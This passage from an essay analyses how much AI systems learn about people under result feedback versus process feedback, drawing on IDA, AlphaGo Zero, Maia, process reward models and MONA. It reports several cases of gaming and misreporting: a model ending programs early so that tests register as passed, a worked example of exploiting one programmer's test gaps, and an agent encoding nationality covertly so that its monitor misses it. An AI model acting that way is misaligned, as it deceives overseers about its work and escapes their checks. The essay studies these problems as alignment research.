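A task can require 0 bits about people by this test and still contain information about them, because people write the task statement and D includes it. Kumar and Garrabrant note that even abstract puzzles reveal something about their designers, especially if the puzzles encode problems that people care about.

Sudoku is a simple example. The solution to a given grid doesn't depend on anybody's tastes. But by convention a published sudoku has exactly one solution, and experienced solvers use this to rule out any arrangement that would leave two. They are using a fact about puzzle makers. The chain rule for mutual information separates what the puzzle reveals from what its solution adds:

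I(D, C; P) = I(D; P) + I(C; P | D)

For sudoku, I(C; P | D) is zero, but I(D; P) is not. A system that trains on thousands of puzzles could learn something about the people who made them, even though it doesn't need that knowledge to solve a puzzle.

Shah argued in 2019 that most things a capable system could do are of no use to anyone, so to select useful behaviour, the system needs many bits of information about what people want. If one in a million possible plans is acceptable, for example, picking an acceptable one takes about 20 bits.

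The system doesn't have to contain all the information about people, however. A biologist who wants to save lives might ask AlphaFold for the structure of a malaria protein. Her choice of protein reflects her values, but AlphaFold can predict the structure without representing them. She has supplied the information about people herself, as the persuasion researchers did with their prompt.

This is harder for a whole city, where somebody would have to turn a wish for good transport into a specification that a system could follow without knowing what people want. Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that explicit specifications usually leave out things people care about. They also doubt that solving a task such as theorem proving would by itself show how to bring about a good future. Shah's argument is therefore strongest for broad tasks, where people can't supply all the information the system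 needs in advance.

### How narrow can a model of people be?

Even for tasks that depend on people, a system might need only a narrow model of them. Participants in a forum exchange about IDA disagreed over this. One had suggested that realistic imitations of humans would work only in familiar situations and for short periods, and that schemes like IDA were meant to make something useful out of these imitations.

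The other doubted that such limited models would be enough, and gave film-making as an example. To write a happy ending, a system has to know what people count as happy, which may involve nearly everything they value. The plot must be clear enough to follow but not so clear that it leaves no mystery, so the system also has to know what confuses people. Textbooks and news reports raise the same problem across many subjects. An AI that created new industries would have to know what people find boring, embarrassing or oppressive in order to give workers satisfactory conditions in jobs nobody had done before.

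The reply was that amplification might lead models from many different starting points to the same end point, so a mismatch between training data and real situations might not matter. The end point would still have to be useful, and nobody showed that it would be. Even if the reply is right, it means that a narrow model might become a broad one, which doesn't show that a narrow model is enough.

How much a system needs to know about people depends largely on how varied its outputs have to be. A program that teaches only fractions can do a lot with a list of common mistakes, such as adding the tops and bottoms separately to get 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5. A program that teaches any subject will have to cover topics for which nobody has compiled such a list, so it will need some general knowledge of how people misunderstand things.

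The persuasion experiments offer some support for narrow models, because one rule about supplying facts worked well on average across ten policies. But success on average is a lenient standard. The bot in Moore and colleagues' game lacked specific information, and no general rule could show what was missing.

### Splitting a task

Broad tasks usually contain some parts that don't depend on people. In the transit example, let C₁ be the answer to whether A's tunnel will flood, and C₂ the final choice between the designs. The chain rule gives

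I(C₁, C₂; P | D) = I(C₁; P | D) + I(C₂; P | D, C₁)

If flooding depends only on the ground, the rainfall and the tunnel, I(C₁; P | D) is zero. All the information about people is then in the choice of design, which depends on residents' habits and on how much risk they will accept. A model that answered only the question about flooding would need no information about people.

Garrabrant thought that IDA, properly understood, should solve physics problems almost as well if well-intentioned aliens replaced all the humans in it. For a social problem, the aliens could do all the work of splitting it into parts and ask humans only about social facts. Donald Hobson objected that people also supply values too obvious to mention. For example, someone who asks for two strawberries on a plate doesn't add that the world should survive the process. Garrabrant partly agreed. He thought the people inside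 the system would contribute only the basics of human values and its users would supply the rest, but he said he might be wrong.

IDA as Christiano and colleagues describe it doesn't keep value judgments separate from engineering, because it trains the same model on whole questions as well as their parts. If X learns to judge which transit design is better, it learns from answers that include H's value judgments, even if she kept them apart from the engineering when she worked out those answers. To keep her value judgments out of X, developers would have to train it only on the physical subquestions, such as whether a tunnel would flood, and leave a person to decide whether to build it.

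Much less of filmmaking can be separated from knowledge about people. A model could calculate how light falls on a set without any information about audiences, but the plot, the pacing and nearly every line of dialogue depend on the audience.

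## Feedback on results that a program can check

For some tasks, a program rather than a person can judge the result. It can count the points at the end of a game of Go, run software on test inputs, or verify every step of a formal proof. A model that trains on these judgments gets result feedback that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of its work.

The verdicts can still carry some information about people, because people write the checking program. They also choose the training questions and the model's starting point. Let G be the checking program, Q the questions, W₀ the model before training, W the model afterwards, and P the facts about people. If nothing else that depends on people affects training, the data processing inequality gives

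I(W; P) ≤ I(G, Q, W₀; P)

The right-hand side doesn't grow with the number of verdicts, so even a model trained on a billion of them can contain no more information about people than the program, the questions and the starting weights together contained. There is no such fixed limit with a human judge, because each verdict on a new kind of answer can add information about her.

Checking programs vary in how much information about people they contain. A proof checker contains little more than rules of inference. A program that scores Go contains at least one choice that people made for their own convenience, the bonus White gets for moving second. Software tests can contain a lot more. If a test accepts only dates with the day before the month, it contains a fact about the intended users, and a model that passes the test has picked up that fact.

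### Search in place of the expert

In 2017, two groups independently published a training loop for board games that closely resembles IDA but involves no people. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber) calls it Expert Iteration and applies it to Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) uses it for AlphaGo Zero, the predecessor of AlphaZero.

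In AlphaGo Zero, a neural network plays the part of X. Given a position, it produces a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. A search program plays the part of the expert. It runs 1,600 simulations from the current position, favouring moves that the network rates as likely and moves that did well in earlier simulations. When a simulation reaches a position the search has not yet examined, the network evaluates that position, and the search updates its estimates for the moves that led there.

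Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 60% and move B 10%. If B looks better as the search continues, perhaps 1,120 of the 1,600 simulations go through B and 400 through A. In the opening part of the game, the network's training target for this position would be 70% for B and 25% for A. The search amplifies the network, and training distils the result back into it, so the next search starts with better guesses.

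Training minimises this loss:

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) · log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

Here p(a) is the network's probability for move a, π(a) is the search's, v is the network's estimate of the outcome, and z is the actual outcome, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The last term only keeps the network's weights θ small. The middle term is the distillation step, which has a direct counterpart in IDA. The first term, where the rules of Go determine who won, is the external objective. IDA has no such objective, and Christiano and colleagues call this the key difference between their method and Expert Iteration.

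Distillation and amplification both worked well in Hex. Anthony and colleagues trained a network on the choices of a plain search. Without looking ahead, the network won 87 of 162 games against that search, so distillation had lost almost none of the search's playing strength. When they then used the network to guide the search, the combination won 97% of its games against the plain search.

AlphaGo Zero started from random play. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, by 100 games to 0. A larger version, trained for 40 days, reached a rating of 3,055 with its network alone and 5,185 with five seconds of search per move. On this scale, a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four.

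The external objective also let Silver and colleagues check each round of training. A new network replaced the old one as the source of training games only if it won more than 55% of 400 games between them. Anthony and colleagues didn't find such a test necessary in Hex.

### Predicting human moves

In board games, researchers can keep the task fixed and change the feedback. Silver and colleagues trained a second network with the same architecture as AlphaGo Zero's, but on amateur games instead of self-play. They tested how often each network's top choice matched the move a professional had played.

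McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, ran a similar test in chess. They built Maia, a set of nine networks based on AlphaZero's design, each trained on 12 million online games between people in one narrow skill range. They compared Maia with Leela, an open-source version of AlphaZero that learns from self-play, and with Stockfish, an engine that combines search with rules written by experts.

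| System | Game | Source of its play | Human moves predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on people | Go | Amateur games | 54.3% |
| AlphaGo Zero, 3 days | Go | Self-play | 49.0% |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | Go | Self-play | 51.3% |
| Maia | Chess | Games at one skill level | 50.8–52.9% |
| Leela | Chess | Self-play | 26.3–46.0% |
| Stockfish | Chess | Experts' rules and search | 35.4–41.1% |

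Each chess figure is one version's accuracy on the group of players it predicted best. The lowest figure for Leela comes from an early version that played badly.

AlphaGo Zero's network was trained without human games, yet it picked the professional's move about half the time. Professionals try to play good moves and AlphaGo Zero is trained to find them, so their choices often coincide. The longer-trained version played better Go and also predicted professionals' moves better. In Silver and colleagues' results, the self-play networks even predicted the winners of professional games with less error than the network trained on human games (0.177 and 0.180 against 0.207), although that network's training gave very little weight to predicting winners.

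This agreement comes from the game, like the agreement between the physicist and the solver who both work out which way a ball rolls. Conditioning on what good play looks like would remove most of the agreement. The relevant measure of human modelling is how well a network predicts people where they depart from good play.

Maia has a clear advantage in predicting human moves. Each Maia network is most accurate for players close to the skill level it trained on, while one version of Leela matched 40% of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900. Maia also predicted people's blunders better than Leela did. Weakening an engine doesn't make it better at predicting weak players, because it makes different mistakes from theirs. Stronger versions of Stockfish predicted players of almost every skill level better than weaker versions did, including players they would easily beat.

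Adding even a small amount of search lowered Maia's accuracy at predicting people's moves by 5 to 10 percentage points, although search is essential to AlphaZero's strength. In this case, amplification would make the system better at chess but worse at modelling chess players.

Later work has improved on these numbers only modestly where the figures are comparable. *Maia-2* (2024), which covers all skill levels with one model, gains almost two percentage points over the other models tested. It also notes that perfect accuracy is impossible, because even the same player won't always make the same move in the same position. *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) still uses Maia as its baseline, and notes that Maia doesn't explicitly model the thinking behind a move. Maia therefore closely resembles H′, the network that imitates the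 expert's steps in IDA. Both predict what a person will do next from records of what people did before, without needing a theory of how people think.

### Human concepts without human games

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) found many human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network. They included simple ones, such as having both bishops, and complex ones, such as king safety and mobility (how freely the pieces can move). This might look like evidence that the network models humans after all.

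The researchers used probes, small models trained to predict a concept from the network's internal activity. They took positions from 100,000 recorded human games, computed each concept's value with a program, and trained a linear probe to predict that value from each of the network's 20 main layers. For comparison, they trained probes on the raw board position and on random targets. Many concepts were easier to predict from the network's layers than from the raw position, which suggests that the network had computed something relevant to them.

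But McGrath and colleagues define a concept as a function

c(z⁰) → a number

where z⁰ is the position given to the network. For the bishop pair, the function returns 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise. No player's beliefs or habits appear in it. King safety is a human concept in the sense that people noticed it and gave it a name, but it describes the board. Another species that played chess by the same rules would have good reason to notice it too.

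The order in which the networks learned supports this reading. Early in training, AlphaZero's evaluation of positions depended mainly on material (the pieces each side has left), and king safety and mobility became important only later. That resembles a human beginner's progress, but McGrath and colleagues found that AlphaZero did not retrace the history of human play. AlphaGo Zero discovered several of the corner sequences that professionals use, but eventually played previously unknown variations more often. It learned to handle ladders, a kind of capture that people learn as beginners, only much later in training.

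Probing shows that a concept correlates with the network's activity, but not that the network uses the concept to choose moves. It also finds only the concepts researchers look for. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) instead looked for concepts without naming them in advance. It found features in AlphaZero's games that are absent from human games, and had four top grandmasters study examples of the new concepts.

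A concept could be a function of the position and still be about people, such as the chance that a player rated 1100 will blunder there. If a probe could predict that chance from AlphaZero's network more accurately than from the position's objective difficulty alone, the network would contain some information about weak players. It is hard to see where that information could have come from, since AlphaZero trained only on its own games, whereas Maia's training data contains a lot of it.

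### Does the task still outweigh the feedback?

The Go networks are a fair test, for a single task, of Shah's first claim, that the task matters more than the source of feedback. Silver and colleagues compared two ways to train a strong player. The best move in a position doesn't depend on anyone's tastes, so the task requires no information about people. The network trained on human games learned some anyway, while the self-play network had almost no way to do so.

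When a task does not itself require modelling humans, the feedback can almost entirely determine whether a system learns to model them. This is a real problem for Shah's original claim, but it fits his later position on process feedback in physics.

This evidence doesn't show that feedback generally matters more than the task. Maia is a weaker test than the Go networks because its makers wanted to predict people, which changed both the task and the feedback. Even Maia models little about people compared with a system that writes advertisements. It can predict that a player will overlook a fork, but not what the player would buy. The advertising system would probably model humans more than any of the others, however its makers trained it.

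### Language models with checkable answers

Developers now use similar result feedback to train language models on mathematics and programming. In January 2025, DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a language model trained by reinforcement learning without first being trained on worked examples of reasoning. A program checked whether the model's final answer to a mathematics problem was correct or whether its code passed tests. Another rule rewarded the model for putting its reasoning and answer in the right places. On problems from a competition for strong high-school students, its first-attempt success rate rose from about 16% to over 70%.

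R1-Zero's reasoning became hard to read and sometimes mixed languages within one solution. The reward did not discourage this, because the checker did not test whether a reader could follow the reasoning. For the next model, R1, DeepSeek added a small set of readable worked examples and a reward for language consistency, measured as the share of words in the intended language. DeepSeek reported that this reward slightly lowered performance but made the reasoning more pleasant to read.

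The language-consistency reward is a program, like the one that checks answers, but its designers based it on a fact about people, that readers prefer reasoning in one language. The bound at the start of this section allows for such cases, because the fact reaches the model through G. The fact is also very limited. A model could get the full reward without having learned why readers have this preference, or which of its sentences would confuse them.

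However, R1-Zero can't show how little a language model needs to know about people, because it started from a model that had already learned from an enormous amount of human writing, whereas AlphaGo Zero started from random weights. In terms of the bound, I(W₀; P) was large before the first checked answer. R1-Zero does illustrate that the reward itself put little pressure on the model to stay understandable, which matters for anyone who hopes to supervise it by reading its reasoning.

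### Modelling the checker

If a checking program accepts every correct answer and rejects all others, a model gains nothing from learning about the checker beyond what it needs for the task. But a checker can make mistakes, and the model then scores best by learning what the checker accepts.

AlphaGo Zero had a small problem of this kind. To save computation, it resigned games that looked lost, so the recorded winner of those games came from its own estimates rather than the final score, and any mistakes had nothing to do with people. Silver and colleagues therefore made it play 10% of the games to the end, and set the resignation threshold so that it would have won fewer than 5% of the games it resigned.

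A model can often exploit mistakes in software tests without knowing who wrote the tests. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI reported that a model in training had learned to end a program early in a way that the checker recorded as success, before all the tests had run. To exploit such a flaw, the model does need to know something about the checker. It can find the flaw by trial and error, and the reward will then reinforce the behaviour that exploits it.

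Knowing the author becomes useful when there are many checkers and the same person's habits affect them all. Suppose one programmer writes the tests for thousands of tasks, and forgets to test unusual inputs in 30% of them. An honest solution passes 60% of the time on any task. A shortcut that ignores unusual inputs always passes where the programmer forgot them, and never passes elsewhere. A model that always attempts the honest solution passes 60% of the time, and one that always takes the shortcut passes 30%. If the model can predict where the programmer forgot, it can take the shortcut there and attempt the honest solution elsewhere, which gives

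0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72

Predicting the programmer therefore adds 12 percentage points. Perhaps he tends to forget when the task description is long or involves dates. A model that has learned these patterns has learned something about him and uses it to choose its output, even though it never received a judgment from him directly.

This model is still narrow, covering only what one programmer overlooks when he writes tests. Better tests would remove the incentive to learn it. The incentive also depends on his mistakes being predictable. If he forgot unusual inputs at random, and nothing in the task description indicated which ones, modelling him would not help.

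### IDA with result feedback alone

In the 2021 discussion, Shah pointed out that developers could run IDA without process feedback. They could tell the human experts to write down only results, or replace the experts with a program that evaluates results. He had agreed that information about people would enter a physics system, but leaving out process feedback would remove most of the route by which it enters.

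Shah and Garrabrant also agreed that giving feedback only on results would defeat most of the purpose. Shah compared debate without process feedback to AlphaZero, since two systems would just be competing to win, and Garrabrant said he wouldn't even want to call it debate. Garrabrant guessed that the people most excited about these schemes would lose interest if the feedback were only on results, and Shah said he would too.

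If a program can check the answers, developers can train a model directly on the results of those checks, and the expert at most speeds up training. IDA is meant to answer questions that no program can check, such as which transit system a city should build.

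## Feedback on the steps of the work

Besides approving final answers, the people in an IDA system choose the subquestions, decide which subanswers to trust, and judge when the subanswers together answer the original question. Garrabrant and Shah's 2021 discussion centered on how much a system learns from this oversight about the people who provide it.

### The argument that changed Shah's mind

Bensinger (2021), in *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI*, published the transcript. Shah's restatement of Garrabrant's objection comes down to four steps:

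1. The results of work in a field like physics can be largely independent of people.
2. IDA has people oversee how the system reaches an answer, whatever the task is.
3. No correct, human-independent standard exists for judging how someone reached an answer.
4. The overseers' verdicts therefore contain information about the overseers, and a system that trains on those verdicts picks it up.

Garrabrant agreed that this was what he had said, and added that he endorsed it, at least for the time being.

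Shah then estimated that feedback on process would multiply the amount of human information by about ten for a system that does physics, and add about 1% for one that does sales or marketing. He said he had made up the ten, and he gave no calculation for the 1%.

### Eight routes to one answer

The two estimates look very different, but the same overseer with the same tastes could produce both.

Suppose a physics problem has eight valid and equally good solution routes, such as using conservation of energy or adding up forces. The overseer approves two and rejects the other six because she finds them inelegant. She could have approved any of 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 pairs. If every pair was equally likely beforehand, her verdicts provide log₂ 28 ≈ 4.81 bits of information about her taste.

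Now suppose the correct output of the physics task depends on people in only one respect, the units they want the answer in. If 88% of the populations we can imagine would want metric units, the task requires

−0.88 · log₂ 0.88 − 0.12 · log₂ 0.12 ≈ 0.53 bits

A marketing task requires far more. Suppose the best campaign depends on 481 yes-or-no facts about customers, each as uncertain as a coin toss, and the same overseer judges the work by choosing two of eight equally good ways to plan a campaign.

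| | Physics | Marketing |
|---|---|---|
| Information about people that the task requires | 0.53 bits | 481 bits |
| Information that the overseer's verdicts add | 4.81 bits | 4.81 bits |
| Total | 5.34 bits | 485.81 bits |
| Effect of process feedback | Ten times as much | 1% more |

The numbers are fictional, so they don't support Shah's estimates. But they show that he could be right about both fields even if overseers reveal the same amount about themselves in each and only the baseline differs.

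Even after a tenfold increase, the physics system ends up with only 5.34 bits, while a marketing system without any process feedback needs 481, or ninety times as many. So in this example, Shah's original claim that the task matters more than the source of feedback holds when we compare physics with marketing, but not when we compare two ways of training a physics system.

The example assumes that the overseer has only one taste. If she had ten unrelated such tastes, each for a different kind of problem, her verdicts could reveal 48 bits, a 10% increase even in marketing. But a marketing system that already has a lot of information about people might infer some of her tastes, and then her verdicts would add less.

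The most important assumption is that the overseer has tastes of her own. If she approved all eight routes, as any other competent overseer would, we could learn nothing about her from her verdicts. She would be applying a human-independent standard, which the third step of the argument says does not exist.

### People who grade mathematics

Mathematics is a good place to look for such a standard because mathematicians have unusually high agreement about validity. But the first large studies of process feedback in mathematics relied on human graders.

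*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman et al., 2022) used grade-school problems with whole-number answers that a program could check. The researchers had no reliable program for checking the steps in between, so they asked people to mark the first step with a major mistake.

Models trained on final answers got 23.5% of the problems wrong, and models trained to imitate solutions written by people got 22.3% wrong. The difference in reasoning was larger: among solutions with the right answer, 19.8% of those from the models trained on final answers contained a faulty step, compared with 11.4% of those from the models trained to imitate people's solutions. One model, asked how many face masks a man uses in two days, correctly found that he uses six a day, then wrote that there are two days in a day, and still reached the right answer of twelve.

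The 11.4% is an average over graders who often disagreed, even about problems for children. Both graders found a faulty step in 4.8% of the solutions, and at least one did in 18.0%, so they disagreed about roughly one solution in eight. Some of this was probably inattention, which a model can't learn to predict, so it reveals little about a grader. A model could learn a consistent difference in what graders count as a major mistake, and that would reveal more about them.

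Another finding counts against Shah's premise. Uesato and colleagues trained a second model to predict only whether a solution would reach the right answer. Its judgments of individual steps agreed with the human graders 85% of the time, more often than with the labels it had trained on (77%). The researchers suspect that recognising a correct step is easier to learn than working out the answer. So for simple arithmetic, a model can come close to human judgments of steps without training on any, although this one had already learned from human text.

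They warn against generalising from this. A faulty step in mathematics usually makes the answer wrong, so training on answers discourages faulty steps. In other fields a bad step may improve the measured result, as when an assistant manipulates its users into reporting that they are satisfied.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, collected about 800,000 human labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions to harder problems. They wrote that there was "no simple way to automate process supervision". They used the labels to train a model that picks the best of many attempted solutions. On recent science and mathematics exams, its picks were correct 72.9% of the time, against 63.8% for a model trained on final answers. The two models had different training data, but training on steps also did better in a controlled comparison with smaller models.

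Graders judged more than whether a step was valid. They could mark it as positive, negative or neutral, and neutral included steps that were technically valid but poor suggestions. Two good mathematicians might disagree about which suggestions are poor, much as they might about the overseer's preference for two routes out of eight.

Lightman and colleagues tried to keep such differences small. Before the main phase, each grader had to label 30 test questions and agree with the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time. The researchers later removed graders whose work got worse. The labels therefore contain less information about any single grader, and more of the remaining information reflects the researchers' own idea of a reasonable step.

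### Grading steps without people

Automating process supervision has become much easier since 2023. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes one widely used method, Math-Shepherd. A model writes several continuations of a partial solution, and the score for the solution's latest step is the share of continuations that reach the known answer. If six of eight do, the step scores 0.75.

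No person grades anything here, but the method needs the correct final answer. It uses feedback on the result to score each step. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) points out that these scores depend heavily on the model that writes the continuations. A clever first step may score badly because the model can't follow it up. The labels then reflect that model's weaknesses instead of a grader's tastes, as human labels would.

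Proof checkers don't need a known answer. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) used Lean, a program that verifies proofs written in a formal language. A language model wrote each step of a proof twice, once in ordinary prose and once in Lean's language, and Lean checked the formal versions in order. Every step before the first failure was labelled "correct", and the failing step and everything after it "incorrect". A second model then used the error message to classify the failure as a mathematical error or only a syntax error, and the researchers kept only the failures it classified as mathematical.

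This produced 152,005 labelled steps without human grading. The researchers then trained a small model on the prose versions, and trained another copy in the same way on the human labels that Lightman and colleagues had collected. The copy trained on Lean's labels did better on four of five tests of proof checking, by 4.1 to 14.4 percentage points. One of those four tests came from the same pipeline as that copy's training data, and Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gain may come from training on proofs rather than from better labels. Even so, human verdicts are no longer necessary for useful feedback on the steps of a proof.

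The model trained on human labels won the fifth test by 8.1 points. The problems resembled its training data, and the test counts a missing justification as an error only if it makes the solution invalid. Lean's labels, by contrast, can mark a true step as an error because the proof doesn't justify it. Both rules are reasonable, and mathematics doesn't determine which one to use when grading prose, because how much a writer may leave out depends on the reader.

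Graders also need a convention for steps that follow a mistake. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) considers only the position of the first error, because it may be unclear what "correct" means for later steps. Lightman and colleagues stopped grading at the first error, while the Lean labels mark all later steps as incorrect. But such a convention takes one sentence to state and is the same for every proof, so a model that learns it has learned very little about people.

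A larger gap is that Lean checks only whether a step is valid. It would accept all eight routes in the physics example, so its output would contain no information about anyone's taste, but it also wouldn't help anyone choose a route likely to work. Someone who splits up a hard problem needs to know which subquestions are worth asking.

Outside mathematics, even the correctness of a single step may be unclear. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that for AI agents, which take actions in some environment, developers have to estimate a step's correctness from the eventual outcome. In *PRO-Step* (2026), which studies models that look up documents to answer questions, the researchers graded 50 runs themselves and compared their labels with those of a language model. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement), was 0.82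 for steps that gave an answer, 0.52 for searches, and 0.12 for reasoning steps. The researchers attribute the last figure to the subjectivity of judging whether reasoning adds useful new information.

The sample is small, and one of the graders was a model, so some of the disagreement may come from the model's mistakes. But we would expect this pattern if Shah's premise were true of some steps and false of others.

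| Question about a step | What can settle it without a human judge | Where that runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Does it follow from earlier steps? | A proof checker | Arguments that nobody can put into a formal language |
| Does it make a correct answer more likely? | Sampled continuations | Questions whose answers no program can check |
| Does it leave out too much? | A written convention | Readers who need more or less than the convention provides |
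| Was it a sensible thing to try? | The eventual result, if there is one | Most planning and much research |

Physics appears in every row. A program may be able to check a derivation, but it can't judge whether an approximation is good enough for the purpose or whether an experiment is worth a year's work. Shah's premise therefore looks too strong for the mathematical part of physics but still plausible for the rest. It looks right for the transit question, because neither the steps nor the answer can be checked independently.

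### Approval in place of outcomes

Some safety researchers want feedback to depend more on the overseer's judgment. *MONA* (short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), with Shah as senior author, makes one such proposal.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns to choose the action a in situation s that maximises

r(s, a) + expected later rewards

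The later rewards teach it to plan ahead, but they can also teach it plans that no overseer would understand or want. MONA removes them and has the agent maximise

r(s, a) + approval(s, a)

where the approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later on. The agent can still learn to act with the future in mind, but only in ways whose point the overseer can see.

In one experiment, the agent first rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

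With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learned to convey the applicant's nationality covertly through its tone. It described an English applicant's finances more doubtfully than those of a Welsh applicant with identical figures, and the monitor detected almost none of this. With MONA, the agent did about as well as it could without using nationality.

The approval has to be independent of what happens next. When Farquhar and colleagues instead based it on the decisions of a frozen copy of the model, the agent went back to hiding the nationality in its wording. They exclude several automatic ways of grading steps, including Math-Shepherd's, because those methods grade a step by where it leads.

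This matters for human modelling because it removes one of the two substitutes for human graders. A proof checker would still be allowed, since it judges the step itself, but it can't predict how useful the step will be later, which MONA needs its overseer to do. If the overseer is a person, MONA uses her expectations in place of later rewards, which may have nothing to do with her.

Her expectations are informative about her to the extent that another competent overseer's would differ. If she could predict the future perfectly, her approval would equal the true value of each action and reveal nothing about her except what she wants. When her predictions are imperfect, her approval can be wrong. For example, top Go players at first thought AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol was a blunder. An agent trained on their approval would have learned to avoid the move, and so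 would have learned the players' misjudgment. Farquhar and colleagues accept this limitation, and say that such a move would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA.

They list six ways to construct the approval, roughly from safest to least safe. In the first, the overseer predicts how she herself would finish the task, and approves an action only if it would help her do so. In the second, she estimates how useful the action would be to the agent, which is easier for her because plans are easier to judge than to make. Later options involve simulations. In the last, she observes the real outcome and rewards the agent accordingly, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

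The options are listed roughly in order of how much information they give about the overseer, from most to least. The first would teach an agent how a particular person works, while the last would teach it nothing about her except what the outcome depends on. One exception is the third option, which hands the prediction to a better forecaster, such as a prediction market, so the agent would learn about the traders as well. Developers can also use a hand-coded rule or an AI system as the overseer.

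The MONA experiments used language models and computed scores as overseers, so they don't measure how much an agent would learn about a person. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained with MONA has no incentive to influence its later rewards. But the agent still has an incentive to influence the approval of its current action, for example by making a human rater believe that the action will turn out well, and knowing what the rater finds convincing would help it do that.

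### Would aliens do as well?

Shah's premise would fail if people had a core method of making decisions that isn't specific to humans. Garrabrant imagined such a method but said he was uncertain whether people have one. He gave the example of a core method for solving differential equations, which experts might be able to use but not write down as code.

His suggestion that well-intentioned aliens could replace the people in IDA is a way to test this idea. If the method isn't specific to any one group, competent aliens should have it too, and the system should work almost as well with them as with the experts.

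But a system could pass that test and still contain a lot of information about people. Suppose the human overseers approve the first two of the eight routes and the aliens approve the last two. All eight lead to the right answer, so both systems solve the problem equally well, yet each has picked up 4.81 bits about its own overseers. Equal performance shows that the work doesn't require human habits, but a system trained by humans may still have them.

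To keep out models of humans, the human and alien experts would have to produce the same training data. This is easiest if the answerer trains only on final answers, as in the permutation example, and hardest for the human predictor, H′, which trains on every subquestion.

Donald Hobson, who took part in the discussion, objected that aliens wouldn't understand English, and that an IDA system gets its English from the people inside it. Garrabrant replied that the people inside are there to solve physics problems safely, not to bring human values into physics, and that any social facts should come through a separate channel.

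This reply deals with values better than with language. Users could state some physics problems entirely in equations, which aliens could learn to read without learning much about us, but most requests aren't like that. If an engineer asks for a bridge design with "a reasonable margin of safety", somebody in the system has to know what engineers mean by "reasonable". A separate channel could perhaps supply that knowledge too, but the expert would need to recognise when to use it, and the system would still contain the information.

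Hobson's other objection was that side channels would remain even if the experts had learned to follow a sufficiently reliable algorithm, as Garrabrant had in mind. Experts who only solve equations still reveal habits that have nothing to do with equations, such as how they phrase a subquestion or which of two equivalent forms they write down. A model trained on their work could learn these habits.

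Garrabrant agreed that such channels exist in theory and would be a worry in the limit. He thought a system might still become very useful before they interfered, and that it might be able to monitor itself for them. Hobson said this was fair enough. Later, when discussing the experts' motives, Garrabrant said he had hope only for versions of IDA in which people follow sufficiently strict procedures.

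In the eight-route example, strict procedures would also help to keep out information about the experts. Suppose a rule excludes five of the routes and the overseer approves two of the remaining three. There are then three possible pairs instead of 28, so her verdicts reveal log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, instead of 4.81. The physics system would end up with four times the human information its task requires, instead of ten times. If the rule settled the choice completely, her verdicts would reveal nothing about her, and the system would learn only the rule.

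The difficulty is that a programmer can often turn a complete rule into code, and then no person is needed. In the 2018 experiments, for example, a program played the expert. People are useful as experts when the procedure includes a step nobody can program, such as deciding whether a subquestion is relevant. Strict procedures keep human information out only if everyone who follows them makes such decisions in the same way.

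Some judgments are probably like this. Nearly everyone can see whether a rough sketch shows a triangle, long before they could write a program to do it, and aliens with eyes would presumably agree with us. Judging whether a subquestion is relevant to choosing a transit system seems much less likely to be like this. The 75% agreement that Lightman and colleagues required of their graders shows how much room for individual judgment can remain even in mathematics, with written instructions and a test to pass.

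## Predicting the judge instead of answering the question

The labels used to train a physics system depend on the beliefs of the judges who wrote them, although the correct answers don't. If the judges make mistakes, a system can match more of their labels by predicting the judges than by getting the physics right. Training then rewards the system for modelling people, even though the task requires no knowledge of them. Flawed software tests can similarly reward a model for learning a programmer's habits.

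Suppose the task is to mark proposed answers to physics problems as right or wrong, and the judges mislabel 3% of the answers. A system that always marks correctly matches 97% of the judges' labels. A system that predicts the labels can match all of them if the judges' mistakes follow a pattern. It needs nearly as much physics as the first system, since the judges are usually right, but it also has to predict their mistakes.

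### Fewer errors

Better judges reduce this advantage but don't remove it. In a set of 10,000 labels, predicting the judges matches up to 300 more labels than answering correctly when the judges' error rate is 3%, and up to 50 more when it is 0.5%.

Fifty labels may not seem worth a model of the judges. One way to check is to count the bits needed to specify a system and then correct its mistakes. A system that knows the physics, and knows that 3% of the labels are wrong but not which ones, still has

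−0.03 · log₂ 0.03 − 0.97 · log₂ 0.97 ≈ 0.194 bits

of uncertainty about each label. At 0.5%, this falls to 0.045 bits. A system that predicts the judges perfectly has no uncertainty left, but it takes more bits to specify because it includes their habits. If the habits take 10,000 bits, predicting the judges gives the shorter total above about 51,000 labels at a 3% error rate, and above about 220,000 at 0.5%. So a sixfold drop in errors raises the threshold only about fourfold, and a million labels would exceed it either way.

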